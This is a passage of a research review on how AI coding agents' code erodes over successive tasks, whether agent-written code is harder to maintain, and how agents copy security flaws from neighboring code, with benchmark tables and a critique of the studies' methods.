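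Those scores are low partly because a strict pass allows no failed tests. An agent that makes a mistake at the second checkpoint and never repairs it starts the third with an inherited test failure (a test of earlier work that already fails) and cannot get another strict pass on that problem. GPT-5.5 had an isolated pass on 28.1% of checkpoints and a core pass on 66.8%. *Metrics-in-the-Loop* (Chapados, Gagné and Dziri, 2026) instead uses the share of hidden tests passed, and reports that newer models are close to the maximum. So the programs mostly work, but nearly all have some fault. A low strict score is not evidence of decay, since an agent could score badly even if its code were equally good at every checkpoint.

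The evidence of decay comes from the quality metrics. Erosion rose in 77% of trajectories (one agent's runs through one problem), and verbosity rose in 75.5%. The average number of functions with a CC of at least 10 went from 3.6 to 23.7. Some of that increase is unavoidable when a program gains features, but erosion is a share of the total, so it would stay the same if a program grew evenly. These programs grew unevenly, with new decisions collecting in functions that were already complex.

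Claude Opus 4.7's work on a problem called forge shows how this happens. Forge is a command-line tool for managing computing resources. At the first checkpoint, the program's main function had 38 lines and a CC of 13, and it used a standard Python library to read the user's options. By the eighth, it had 240 lines, and its CC had risen at every checkpoint to reach 92. The agent had dropped the library and was reading seven options by hand, each through its own pair of nearly identical branches, without writing a shared helper function. By the formula above, the function's mass grew about 18-fold, from roughly 80 to 1,425.

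The rise in verbosity came almost entirely from duplicated code, which grew by 96% over the trajectories. The density of wordy patterns grew by only 0.3%.

### Models released since GPT-5.5

By November 2026, Snorkel AI's leaderboard had results for several newer models. The effort column shows how much reasoning each model was set to do.

| Model | Effort | Strict score | Erosion | Verbosity | Cost per checkpoint |
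|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (for comparison) | High | 14.80% | 0.494 | 0.319 | $1.51 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Extra high | 14.29% | 0.658 | 0.376 | $3.84 |
| GLM 5.3 | Extra high | 12.24% | 0.561 | 0.316 | $1.86 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Extra high | 13.27% | 0.467 | 0.240 | $7.91 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Medium | 14.29% | 0.700 | 0.347 | $0.99 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Extra high | 12.76% | 0.495 | 0.240 | $4.17 |
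| GPT-6 Sol | Medium | 15.31% | 0.789 | 0.391 | $1.25 |
| GPT-6 Sol | Extra high | 13.27% | 0.754 | 0.363 | $2.64 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Medium | 14.80% | 0.704 | 0.218 | $0.91 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Medium | 14.80% | 0.701 | 0.229 | $1.33 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Extra high | 16.33% | 0.559 | 0.158 | $3.87 |

GPT-6 Astra's record score of 16.33% corresponds to 32 checkpoints, three more than GPT-5.5's score. Each score on the leaderboard comes from a single run, so that gap could easily be luck. The leaderboard had no results yet for Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, which were already on some of Snorkel's other leaderboards.

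Erosion has hardly improved. Only Fable 5.1 had less erosion than GPT-5.5, and GPT-6 Sol's 0.789 at medium effort was the highest on the leaderboard. More reasoning reduced it, most of all for Opus 5.5, where erosion fell from 0.700 to 0.495 at about four times the cost. Verbosity has improved more, at least in OpenAI's and Anthropic's best models. These figures are averages over all the checkpoints, so they show how eroded the code was overall but not whether it was still getting worse at the end.

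A much smaller test produced a higher figure. In the Agentic AI Foundation's *Dex Horthy*, a September 2026 interview, the founder of the developer-tools company HumanLayer reports that Fable and Sol each had strict passes on 10 of 30 checkpoints (33.3%). He used only six of the 36 problems, so the result isn't comparable with the full leaderboard, and he says it isn't statistically conclusive. He also saw defects build up in every model's code.

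### Do people's projects decay as well?

SlopCodeBench computed the same metrics for 473 Python repositories, ranging from hobby projects to major frameworks. It sampled up to 30 commits from each repository's history, 13,667 in total.

| Measure | Agents | Human repositories |
|---|---|---|
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Rise in erosion per step | 0.0264 | 0.0053 |
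| Rise in verbosity per step | 0.0144 | 0.0022 |
| Histories in which erosion rose | 77% | 53% |
| Histories in which verbosity rose | 75.5% | 68% |

People's code also tends to get wordier over time, nearly as often as agents' code, but by much less. The difference in erosion is clearer, since it rose in only about half of the human projects. This fits the mixed evidence for Lehman's law of rising complexity.

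The rates per step are difficult to compare. A step is one new installment of requirements for an agent, but for a human project it is the gap between two sampled commits, which would average about 100 commits in a repository with 3,000. This difference favors the agents. Two others favor the human projects. A share changes more slowly in a large, old codebase than in a small, new one, and the repositories are all maintained projects, so messy ones that were abandoned are less likely to be in the sample. A fairer test would give the same 36 problems to human programmers, one checkpoint at a time.

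Some of the recent human commits probably contain AI-written code. Among 321 repositories with enough commits before and after January 2024, 59% were more eroded afterwards, but the median rise in erosion was only 0.014, about half of what an agent adds in one checkpoint.

A high score also doesn't always mean that the code is bad. Hugging Face's Transformers, one of the most widely used AI libraries, has a verbosity of 0.451, slightly above the agents' average, because it keeps a separate implementation for each family of models. The most popular repositories were a little more eroded on average (0.37) than the hobby projects (0.33), so moderate erosion evidently doesn't stop a project from succeeding.

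Verbosity also depends on how the benchmark's maintainers count it. The same Claude Opus 4.5 run has a verbosity of 0.297 in an older version of Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* and 0.434 in November 2026, presumably because the rules for flagging lines changed. On the newer leaderboard, the column labeled as the share of lines with wordy patterns is above 76% for every run, even though verbosity, which by definition includes all those lines, never exceeds 52%. Small differences in verbosity between models are therefore unreliable. The gap between agents and people is more reliable. *If coding is solved, what now?* (Sebastian, 2026) gives averages of 0.33 for agents and 0.15 for established repositories. Both are lower than the figures in the table, but their ratio is almost the same.

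### Asking for cleaner code

The default prompt in SlopCodeBench tells the agent that it only has to write a program that fully meets the specification. An agent that takes this literally has no reason to keep the code tidy. The default results therefore show what agents do when nobody asks for quality, and some of the decay may not depart from the user's intent.

The researchers also tried two prompts with instructions about code quality on GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. The "anti-slop" prompt listed habits to avoid, such as oversized functions, heavy nesting and unnecessary defensive checks. The "plan-first" prompt instructed the agent to plan before coding, write a simple solution and then restructure it.

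| Model and prompt | Strict score | Erosion | Verbosity | Cost per checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex, default | 11.2% | 0.64 | 0.46 | $0.66 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex, anti-slop | 11.2% | 0.42 | 0.31 | $0.73 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex, plan-first | 8.2% | 0.55 | 0.40 | $0.68 |
| GPT-5.4, default | 10.7% | 0.51 | 0.33 | $0.72 |
| GPT-5.4, anti-slop | 9.2% | 0.28 | 0.24 | $0.90 |
| GPT-5.4, plan-first | 9.7% | 0.39 | 0.30 | $0.83 |
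| GPT-5.5, default | 14.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 | $1.51 |
| GPT-5.5, anti-slop | 9.2% | 0.21 | 0.21 | $1.68 |
| GPT-5.5, plan-first | 8.2% | 0.29 | 0.25 | $1.61 |

The anti-slop prompt reduced verbosity by roughly 28% to 36% and erosion by 34% to 58%. The researchers summarize both reductions as "up to a third", which is about right for verbosity but much too low for erosion. With this prompt, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 wrote code that was less eroded than the average human repository. So the finding that agents' code is twice as eroded as people's depends partly on the prompt the agents were given.

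The code still got worse from one checkpoint to the next at much the same rate, but it started out better. The exception was GPT-5.4 with the anti-slop prompt, whose code improved between start and finish. If erosion kept rising at the agents' average rate of 0.0264 per checkpoint, GPT-5.5's advantage of 0.28 would equal about 11 checkpoints of erosion. That is more checkpoints than any problem in the benchmark has, but a small part of the booking service's 200 changes.

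The wording of the anti-slop prompt may have contributed to this. From the second checkpoint on, it included an instruction to focus only on adding the new features, which discourages the restructuring that limits erosion. The wording can't be the whole explanation, because the plan-first prompt included an instruction to restructure every time and the code still decayed.

The two prompts that made the code cleaner also raised the cost per checkpoint by 12.1% on average. Under the anti-slop prompt, GPT-5.5's strict passes fell from 29 checkpoints to 18, although GPT-5.3 Codex lost none.

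### Naming the functions that are too complex

An instruction given at the start of a task can lose its effect as the work goes on. Chapados and colleagues instead gave agents a measurement after every turn that changed the code. In November 2026, they reported tests of four newer models on 35 of the SlopCodeBench problems. The agent received a short message listing each function it had just changed that had a CC above 6, with a request to bring the function under that limit. A control group received the same instructions equally often, but without the measurements.

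| Model | Final erosion with reminders only | Final erosion with measurements |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.430 | 0.002 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.530 | 0.001 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.046 | 0.001 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.696 | 0.004 |

With the measurements, average erosion stayed at or below 0.022 at every checkpoint, so it did not accumulate. The measurements added little for Claude Haiku 5.5, because the repeated reminder had already lowered its erosion by 0.383 compared with no messages.

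Much of this improvement comes from splitting functions, as in the worked example. To measure how much, Chapados and colleagues folded helper functions that the program used only once back into the functions that called them. For the three models other than Haiku, only 8% to 18% of the difference in erosion remained. The agents did simplify some things, since total branching in those three models' code fell by 14% to 21%. But the drop in erosion from 0.53 to almost nothing greatly overstates how much simpler the code became.

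The simpler structure did not make the programs more correct. When the messages also reported which lines the agent's own tests had missed, the share of hidden tests passed was 1.7 percentage points lower (95% interval 3.6 lower to 0.1 higher). A second analysis of the same runs pointed to a small loss, and Chapados and colleagues say they cannot rule one out.

### From small new programs to real projects

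The SlopCodeBench programs are all new and small, and so far they are all in Python. The agent makes every design decision, and nobody reviews its code between checkpoints, so the benchmark is closest to a project whose owner merges whatever passes the tests. In the logged sessions that Tang and colleagues studied, by contrast, developers constantly corrected their agents.

In another of Chapados and colleagues' experiments, agents had to update published Python projects to their next release, in 35 tasks from the SWE-EVO benchmark. The projects began with an average erosion of 0.330, close to the average for human repositories in SlopCodeBench. With only the general reminder, the agents changed it by less than 0.001 on average, regardless of model. Adding one release to a large, well-built project therefore does not visibly erode it. However, most of the final code was still the original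 code, so even poor additions could hardly have changed the overall score. Each project also went through only one update, and it would take many in a row to find out whether the small changes add up.

A few accounts cover longer projects. HumanLayer let agents run a project with light supervision for three or four months and left questionable code in place to see whether they could recover. According to the Agentic AI Foundation interview, the code grew to between 30,000 and 40,000 lines, including a very complicated system of four processes that passed messages to one another, and the company eventually shelved all of it. HumanLayer sells software that keeps engineers involved in agents' work, so it has a commercial interest in this account. Sebastian, who works on measuring code quality at Earendil, checked projects he had built largely by prompting AI and found verbosity as high as 0.4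 and erosion as high as 0.75. Those figures resemble the benchmark's, but he doesn't say how he chose the projects.

Even where erosion clearly rises, it may not make the next change harder. SlopCodeBench found almost no correlation (-0.018) between erosion at one checkpoint and success at the next. Erosion's correlation with the cost of the next checkpoint was weak but in the expected direction (0.167). The number of lines correlated more strongly with both success (-0.212) and cost (0.502). Sebastian also found growth in the number of lines a surprisingly good sign of sloppy code, though he expects it to stop working as soon as anyone optimizes for it.

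Chapados and colleagues suggest that these programs are too small for structure to matter much yet. They also suggest that human ideas of clean code may not suit agents, which read code differently from people. A correlation across checkpoints can't show whether either explanation is right, because long programs tend to come late in a problem, when requirements may be harder anyway. A better experiment would give agents the same next task in two versions of a program that behave alike but differ in structure.

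## Is agent-written code harder for the next agent or person to change?

An agent may fail the tenth task on a project because it inherited bad code or because the task is hard. SlopCodeBench can't separate these explanations, because each agent attempts each task only on top of its own earlier code. EvoCode-Bench's comparison with a reference solution did not show whether bugs or bad design held the agents back. This matters for slow harm because tests can catch many bugs before a merge but don't catch a tangled design.

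### One task, two histories

*Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark called SWE-Maintain to separate the two explanations. The benchmark contains 100 episodes from 50 Python projects on GitHub. Each episode is a sequence of three real changes, such as bug fixes and new features, and each change serves as a task with a short instruction and hidden tests.

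All attempts at the first task start from the same code. Each agent then attempts the second and third tasks twice, once from code that contains the developers' earlier changes (the developer-history version) and once from code that contains its own earlier changes, whether or not they worked (the agent-history version). Both versions use the same instruction, model, limits and tests, and each task begins in a fresh session.

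The researchers also replayed the developers' changes in order and checked that each change's tests still passed after later changes, except for a few tests that a later change had deliberately made obsolete. So if an earlier test fails in the agent's history, the cause is something the agent did or left undone.

Five coding systems, including Claude Code and OpenHands, each ran with two models, GPT-5.6-Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. With 200 later tasks, that would make 2,000 pairs of attempts. One combination lacked two episodes, which leaves 1,996. The cost of building on the agent's own work is the average difference within a pair:

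Δ = E[Y(agent history) − Y(developer history)]

Y is 1 if the attempt succeeds and 0 if it fails, and E is the average over all pairs. A pair in which both attempts succeed or both fail adds nothing, so only the disagreements count. On the strictest measure, which I will call full success, the agent must solve the new task and the tests of all earlier tasks must pass as well. Agents reached full success only from the developers' history in 346 pairs and only from their own in 66:

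Δ = (66 − 346) / 1,996 = −14.0 percentage points

On the new task alone, the loss was 5.6 points (95% interval 4.1 to 7.2), and all ten combinations of system and model did worse on their own history. Chance differences between runs don't explain this, because on the first task, where both attempts start from identical code, the agent-history runs did 1.8 points better.

### What the agents inherited

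Full success is a strict standard for an agent building on its own earlier changes. If its first change failed, it can fully succeed on the second task only by also repairing the first, even though it hasn't been asked to and can't see the first task's tests. Pan and colleagues therefore split the pairs by whether the agent's starting code passed all the earlier tests.

| Agent's own starting code | Pairs | Full success only from developers' history | Full success only from own history | Difference in full success | Difference on new task alone |
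|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,996 | 346 | 66 | −14.0 | −5.6 |
| Fails some earlier tests | 1,349 | 308 | 13 | −21.9 | −7.6 |
| Passes all earlier tests | 647 | 38 | 53 | +2.3 | −1.4 |
| Passes them, and next task not already solved | 619 | 36 | 53 | +2.7 | −1.1 |

About two-thirds of the starting points had inherited test failures. Of the attempts built on those starting points, 1.9% ended with all tests passing, compared with 23.7% of attempts at the same tasks that started from the developers' history. The last row leaves out 10 pairs in which the agent's earlier work had already solved the next task and 18 that the researchers couldn't check. The difference in full success in that row was +2.7 points, with a 95% interval from −0.5 to +6.1.

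Pan and colleagues conclude that the problems agents leave for later agents are mainly failing tests, not code that is harder to maintain. They advise practitioners to protect later maintenance by keeping the earlier tests passing rather than by reviewing agents' code for structural drift.

The first part of that conclusion has good support. Even on the new task alone, the starting points with inherited failures account for about nine-tenths of the loss (68% of the pairs, times 7.6 points, is 5.1 of the 5.6 points). For example, in a library that reads patch files, the first task was to add a helper that accepts a patch as a string. The developer had wrapped the string so that the library could read it like an open file. The agent split it into lines and lost the line endings. The next task required the main constructor to accept strings too. The agent solved it when starting from the developer's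 code, but when starting from its own, it copied the faulty line splitting into the constructor and failed.

But much of the broken code the agents inherited had never worked. On average, agents solved 43% of the first tasks, and every failure became an inherited failure for the second. In 28% of the cases with inherited failures, the agent had produced no valid change for the preceding task, so the next attempt started with a missing feature rather than messy code. In another 26%, the tests failed on missing names or mismatched function signatures, which can mean that the agent chose a different name from the developers'. In 38%, the code ran but gave wrong results. Where the inherited failures were all of this last type, the share of new tasks that agents solved was still 4.4 percentage points lower, so wrong behavior does hinder later work.

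Unfinished work could also explain why the loss on the new task grew from 4.0 points at the second task to 7.2 at the third, a result that looks like compounding. The third tasks happened to be easier, so the loss grew less as a share of what agents could solve from the developers' code, from 10% to 14%. Over the same step, the share of starting points with inherited failures rose by almost the same proportion, from roughly 57% to 78%.

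SWE-Maintain carried every change forward, so some of its inherited failures would never have entered a real project. A developer who asks for invoices and gets none won't merge the change. Other failures, like the lost line endings, could easily get past a reviewer. Each change to the booking service did what the developer asked and passed its tests, so the relevant comparison is with the SWE-Maintain cases where the starting code passed. In those cases, agents did about as well starting from their own code as from the developers'.

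### How far the passing cases go

An agent's starting code passes all the earlier tests only if the agent has already succeeded once or twice on that project. These projects are easier. When agents started from the developers' history, they fully succeeded on 54.3% of the tasks in this group, against 23.7% in the other. Difficulty can't explain the difference within a pair, because both attempts face the same task. But the group leaves out most of the code that agents wrote when they were struggling, which is probably the messiest.

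The changes were also small. A typical change, as the developers wrote it, touched 17 lines in one file, and the typical project had 1,744 lines. No agent built on more than two of its own earlier changes. The booking function grew to 600 lines over forty requests, none of which would have looked alarming in a three-task episode.

Pan and colleagues say their result excludes a disadvantage larger than half a point. That is true of full success but not of the new task alone, where the difference was −1.1 points, with an interval from −3.8 to +1.6. The two measures differ because agents more often broke earlier behavior when they worked on the developers' code. A loss of half a point per inherited change is within that interval, and would reach 25 points after 50 changes if it grew linearly.

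The results also depend on the models tested. The best combination solved 53% of the first tasks. A stronger agent would leave fewer tasks unfinished, so the 14-point loss should shrink. But its passing cases would also include harder tasks and bigger changes, and these data don't show whether its code would still be as good a starting point as the developers'.

One bias works against the agents' code, because the later tasks come from projects that grew on the developers' code. In a project for parsing schedules, an agent had to make the code work under Python 3. The developer defined two names once for the whole file, while the agent fixed only the places that the task exercised. Both changes passed their tests and the next task's tests. Later code from the project's history relied on the developer's two names, so at the third task it crashed in the agent's version. The agent's fix was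 narrower, but if the project had grown from it, whoever wrote the later code would have noticed that the names didn't exist. The agents' code kept up despite this bias, which makes the result somewhat more convincing.

The researchers also checked whether properties of an agent's earlier change predicted how the next task went. They found no link between failure and the change's size, its complexity or the number of other files that depended on it, but with only 36 such failures to analyze, only a strong link would have shown up. Agents were more likely to succeed at tasks they had failed when starting from the developers' code if the agent's earlier change was simpler than the developers' or had already touched functions the next task needed. The simplicity result is weak evidence that structure matters, but it is one of 24 estimates, of which about one would be expected to stand out by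 chance.

### Code that passes its tests and behaves differently

An earlier experiment did find a disadvantage in agents' code that passed its tests. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (Patel, Hou and colleagues, 2026) introduced CodeThread, a method that turns a one-task benchmark into a two-step one. The researchers take a project with a known issue and blank out the bodies of the functions involved. An agent fills them in from a written description. They keep the agent's version only if it passes all the existing tests and still has the original issue. The same agent then tries to fix that issue, once in its own version and once in the version people wrote.

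The experiment used four models (Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5, GLM 4.7 and MiniMax M2.5) and tasks from four benchmarks. On the tasks that all four models could attempt, agents did worse on agent-written code in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark. The largest drop was 13.1 points, for GLM 4.7 on SWE-Bench Pro, whose fixes often span several files. Agents did better on agent-written code in three combinations, including a 6.2-point gain for Claude based on only 16 tasks. Averaged over the models, the drop was 4.1 points for bug fixes, 6.3 for new features and 8.2 for refactoring, which means restructuring code without changing what it does.

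Across the full set, the two versions led to different outcomes 454 times. The agent succeeded only on the human code in 64.3% of these cases (about 292) and only on the agent code in the rest (about 162). The calculation used for SWE-Maintain then gives (162 − 292) / 2,517, a loss of about 5 points. CodeThread also requires the old tests to keep passing, so the comparable SWE-Maintain figure is the +2.7, and the two experiments had opposite results.

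Patel and colleagues tested whether messiness explained their result. They fitted a statistical model to 405 of the disagreements, using four standard maintainability metrics and other features of the code to predict which version had succeeded. An odds ratio of 1 means a feature makes no difference, and a ratio above 1 means it favors the human code.

| Feature | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
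| Agent's first version has higher cyclomatic complexity | 0.92 | 0.53 to 1.61 |
| It has higher cognitive complexity (which penalizes nesting) | 1.00 | 0.67 to 1.48 |
| It has higher Halstead volume (a count of operators and operands) | 1.03 | 0.69 to 1.53 |
| It has more lines of executable code | 0.92 | 0.53 to 1.61 |
| It checks inputs or handles errors differently | 1.83 | 1.15 to 2.92 |

Changes in how the code handled inputs and errors predicted the outcome, but none of the metrics for the inherited code did. For example, the human version of a function might stop with an error when a value is missing, while the agent's version silently substitutes an empty value and continues. Both versions pass the existing tests because no test covers a missing value, and the difference appears only when the next task depends on it.

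These results do not rule out an effect of messy code. The intervals are wide enough to include a moderate effect, partly because long functions also tend to be complex, which makes it hard to separate the effects of length and complexity. The whole model explained little of the variation. Patel and colleagues also had a language model examine 262 failures on agent code whose behavior had drifted from the original. It traced 54 of them (20.6%) to the drift and judged most of the others unrelated. Drift may account for a larger share of the extra failures on agent code. If chance produced as many failures on agent code as on human code, only about 130 of the 292 failures on agent code are left to explain, and the 54 would account for roughly two-fifths of those.

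CodeThread's design may also exaggerate the disadvantage. It discards agent versions that happen to fix the original issue in the first step, which removes some of the agents' best work. It also has agents rewrite existing functions, whose human versions may handle odd cases discovered over years of use, whereas agents in SWE-Maintain mostly made small additions and left the rest of the code unchanged. And a language model wrote the descriptions the agents followed. The published example requires the agent to raise an error if two inputs are incompatible, but none of the implementation steps it lists includes such a check. If the descriptions often required checks that the original code lacked, some of the drift came from the instructions rather than the agents' habits.

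Even so, CodeThread shows a gap in the advice to watch only the tests. An agent can change behavior that no test covers and cause problems for the next agent, and a team that relied on passing tests would not notice. This doesn't contradict Pan and colleagues' view that behavior matters more than tidiness, because the change is still a difference in behavior.

### Same behavior, messier code

In *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, Trivedi and Schmitt (2026) tried to isolate the effect of messiness by building six pairs of programs that do the same thing, with one version messier than the other. The programs came from projects of roughly 26,000 to 137,000 lines, far larger than most in SWE-Maintain. For three pairs, agents degraded a clean project by copying logic, adding dead code and folding small functions into big ones. For the other three, agents cleaned up a messy project.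 Tests confirmed that the behavior stayed the same. SonarQube, a static analysis tool, found about 4 to 45 times as many rule violations per thousand lines in the messier versions.

Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, then attempted 33 tasks ten times each on the cleaner and messier code, for 660 trials. Its work passed 91.3% of the hidden tests on the cleaner code and 92.1% on the messier code, so cleanliness made no real difference to its success. But the cleaner code took less effort to work on. The agent read 7.1% fewer tokens (the units of text a model processes), wrote 8.5% fewer, and went back to files it had already edited 34% less often.

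The saving came mostly from tasks that spanned several parts of a program, where the agent read 10.7% fewer tokens. On tasks inside the most complex functions, it read 1.8% more. Splitting a huge function helped when it gave the agent something to search for. In one project, two functions of several hundred lines each became short dispatchers with about ten named helpers each, and the agent read 35% fewer tokens. In another, the cleanup left the central logic alone and scattered helpers around it, and the task took slightly more tokens. Both edits could improve the structural erosion score, which is consistent with the doubts about that measure.

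Individual tasks varied widely, and the agent used fewer input tokens on the cleaner version in only 16 of the 27 tasks designed to show a difference. Both researchers work for SonarSource, which makes SonarQube, though the unchanged pass rate does not serve the company's commercial interest. A more important limit is that the two versions in each pair share the same architecture. The experiment therefore tests clutter and oversized functions within a sound design, and can't show what happens when the design itself has decayed.

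Other evidence suggests messy code can also cause errors. In *Code for Machines, Not Just Humans*, Borg, Tornhill and colleagues (2026) had AI models refactor 5,000 short Python programs from programming competitions. They scored each program with CodeHealth, a measure of how easily people can follow code, and the models broke programs with good scores 15% to 30% less often than the others. This is only a correlation. A tangled program may be tangled because it solves a harder problem, and it also gives a model more to rearrange, which creates more chances for mistakes. The programs had only 60 to 120 lines, and two of the four researchers work for CodeScene, the company behind the score.

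### When a person inherits the code

People still do most of the later work on agent-written code. They account for about 83% of it according to *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (2026), and for about 88% of later commits according to *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026). Experiments in which only agents inherit the code therefore leave out the usual maintainers. A person may struggle with a 600-line function that an agent reads in a second, or may notice that code lacks a permission check when an agent would copy the code as it is.

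*Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which 151 people, nearly all of them professional developers, worked on a small Java web application for finding recipes. In the first phase, people using AI assistants produced 39 solutions, and people working without them produced 37. In the second, 75 new participants each received one of these solutions at random, without knowing whether its author had used AI, and added another feature without using AI themselves.

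| Result of the second phase | Code written with AI | Code written without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median time to finish | 136 minutes | 173 minutes |
| Average CodeHealth afterwards (1 to 10) | 8.49 | 8.44 |
| Median test coverage afterwards | 70% | 70% |
| Average self-rated productivity (1 to 5) | 3.95 | 4.06 |

People who inherited AI-assisted code were 37 minutes faster at the median, but the difference was not statistically significant, with a 95% interval from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower. A second analysis, which adjusted for the original developer's skill, estimated that people who inherited code from habitual AI users took 12.6% less time. That difference was not significant either, with an interval from 46% less time to 33% more.

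That null result is much weaker than the one for agents. Borg and colleagues had planned for at least 128 people in the second phase and got 75, which gave them a 57% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect and a 17% chance of detecting a small one. About half of all participants took breaks, so many of the times are the participants' own estimates. The trial would almost certainly have missed a 10% slowdown in every later change to AI-assisted code.

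Only solutions that passed the acceptance tests went on to the second phase, so the trial resembles the passing cases in SWE-Maintain. In both, working code written with AI was about as easy to build on, one or two handovers later, as working code written without it. However, the trial took place in late 2024, and the participants who worked with AI mostly used assistants such as GitHub Copilot and ChatGPT. The researchers saw no case in which someone handed the whole task to an autonomous agent. A developer who accepts suggestions line by line may know the code better than one who merges an agent's pull request.

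One result resembles the pattern in SlopCodeBench, where new decisions collected in functions that were already complex. Among people who inherited AI-assisted code, 55% made such a function worse, compared with 31% of the others, usually by adding another condition to the search function. But they also cleaned up more of these functions (20% vs. 9%), and the two groups' overall scores were nearly equal.

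### Harm that the next task does not reveal

The experiments support a narrower case for structural decay than the erosion scores suggest. Messy code makes an agent's work somewhat more expensive and may raise the risk of errors when the agent has to reorganize that code. But nobody in these experiments inherited dozens of merged changes that had all passed their tests, or worked on two versions of a program with the same behavior and different architectures. Those are the conditions under which a project like the booking service would be expected to suffer, so the case for decay there has not been tested, let alone refuted.

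A comparison based on the next task can also miss existing damage if the person who wrote the hidden tests didn't think to check every part of the software it affects. Suppose an agent receives the town's instruction to block suspended members in two versions of the booking service, one with a single permission check and one with three. If the tests try only the booking page, the agent succeeds in both versions and Δ is zero, even though a suspended treasurer can still download the invoices in the second version. If the tests also try the invoices and the phone app, the second version is harder and Δ reflects the damage.

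## How do security weaknesses spread from existing code into new code?

The agent can also copy the booking service's invoice check, which still lets in suspended treasurers, into new code. If the developer next asks for a page where clubs manage their waiting lists, the agent will look for existing code that controls access. If it copies the check from the invoice files, suspended members can get into the waiting lists too. This is an example of vulnerability propagation, in which insecure existing code makes an agent's new code less secure.

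### How an agent copies a missing check

Many C programs set aside a fixed amount of memory for a piece of data. Suppose a program reserves 16 bytes for a file's path, and a function adds two bytes to the end of the path. If the path already takes up 15 bytes, the second new byte overwrites whatever is next to the reserved space. The program may crash, or an attacker who controls those bytes may be able to take it over. A bounds check prevents this by rejecting any path that leaves too little room.

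If ten functions in a project build paths this way and none has the check, an agent writing an eleventh has good reasons to imitate them, because they show which library functions the project uses, how it names things and how it reports errors. But if the agent copies the block, the new function will lack the check too. Ordinary tests use short paths, so the new function passes, and a reviewer sees code that looks like everything around it.

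*Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, an ETH Zurich study by Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), tested GPT-5.6 Sol on a task of this kind in OpenSC, a library for smart cards. The instructions explained how to build the path but didn't mention its length. The agent found a file that did the same job for another type of card. In one version of the project, that file had a bounds check, and the agent copied it along with the rest of the block. In the other version, the check was missing from both the file and the agent's copy. Both programs compiled, but the researchers' attack input crashed only the one without the check.

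### Why inconsistent patterns are hard to secure

An agent can hardly pick a bad example when every function in a project has the permission check, but when only half have it, whether the new code includes the check depends on which file the agent opens. Inconsistency also makes flaws harder for people to find, because a function without the check no longer stands out. In the booking service, someone who searches for the text of the original permission check won't find the other two, which the agent wrote differently.

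*A.S.E 2.0* (Yu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case in OpenEMR, a medical records system. Any logged-in user could amend a patient's record, because the page that handled amendments didn't check for the right permission. The project's rule for this appeared only in the file for a different page. Two similar pages had no check at all, and the amendments page tested another permission only to decide how to display its form. The researchers removed the flawed part and had six models rewrite it three times each. When the models saw only the rest of that file, none of the 18 attempts was secure. When they also saw the code containing the rule, 12 were secure, and four others checked the permission only after carrying out the request.

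Agents often don't find a project's security safeguards by themselves. Yu and colleagues traced three combinations of agent and model through 145 tasks based on real vulnerabilities. The agents saw the relevant safeguard in only 27% to 36% of their runs. When the project also contained an insecure example, they saw an insecure example in 43% to 51% of runs. About 71% of their searches included a functional term, such as a file format, and 9% included a security term. A search for similar code tends to find nearby code with the same flaw, while the safeguard may be in a central file that looks nothing like the new code.

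### Experiments that change only the neighboring code

An agent might write insecure code in an insecure project simply because the work there is harder. To rule this out, Sun and colleagues gave agents identical tasks and changed only the security of related code. They measured how often an agent's program worked and withstood the attacks, and compared the rates:

gap = P(success | secure context) − P(success | insecure context)

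In the first of two settings, agents wrote the backend of a web application, the part that runs on the server. The 96 tasks cover 24 applications, each in four combinations of programming language and framework. In the secure and insecure contexts, the project already contained up to five finished applications, which had safeguards only in the secure context. The new application didn't depend on any of them. In the absent context, the project contained no other applications, which shows how secure the agent's code is without examples to follow.

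The researchers tested each backend by using it and then attacking it. In one attack, they requested a file outside the folder that the application was allowed to read and checked whether they got back a marker file they had planted. In others, they tried to insert commands into a database query or read another user's data. A successful attack proves that the flaw exists, but a program that withstands these attacks may still be insecure.

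The second setting uses real C and C++ projects, including FFmpeg and Ghostscript. The researchers chose 20 places where maintainers had once fixed a memory flaw, removed the code there and asked agents to write it again. Each place provides two tasks, one in which similar code elsewhere has the safeguard and one in which it doesn't. No task leaves out the context entirely, because the missing code depends on the project around it. An attempt succeeds if the project builds and an input known to trigger the old flaw no longer triggers it, so code that compiles but does the wrong thing can count as a success.

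### Results for each agent

Three agents attempted every backend task three times. The table shows changes in percentage points from their results without neighbors. Two entries, −3.5 and +2.8, are derived from the published averages.

| Agent | With insecure neighbors | With secure neighbors | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.3 | −4.5 | +1.4 | 5.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | −2.1 | +2.8 | 4.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | −3.5 | +9.0 | 12.5 |
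| Average | −3.4 | +4.4 | 7.8 |

Secure neighboring code helped slightly more than insecure neighboring code hurt. The individual effects are small. A difference of 2.1 points is six of Opus 5's 288 attempts and could be chance. But all three agents did better near secure code and worse near insecure code.

The effect was much larger in the C and C++ projects, where five agents attempted each task five times. The gap averaged 35.4 percentage points and ranged from 25.0 to 49.0, though the study writes all these figures with a percent sign. GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest gap. Its success rate fell from 91.0% in the secure context to 42.0% in the insecure one, a relative drop of 54%.

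The 35.4-point gap can't all be attributed to harm from bad examples. Good examples also helped, and without a test in which the examples were absent, nobody knows how much of the gap they explain. The tasks also favor copying, because they include only places with similar code elsewhere in the project and require the agent to read the surrounding code. Most new code probably has no such close match.

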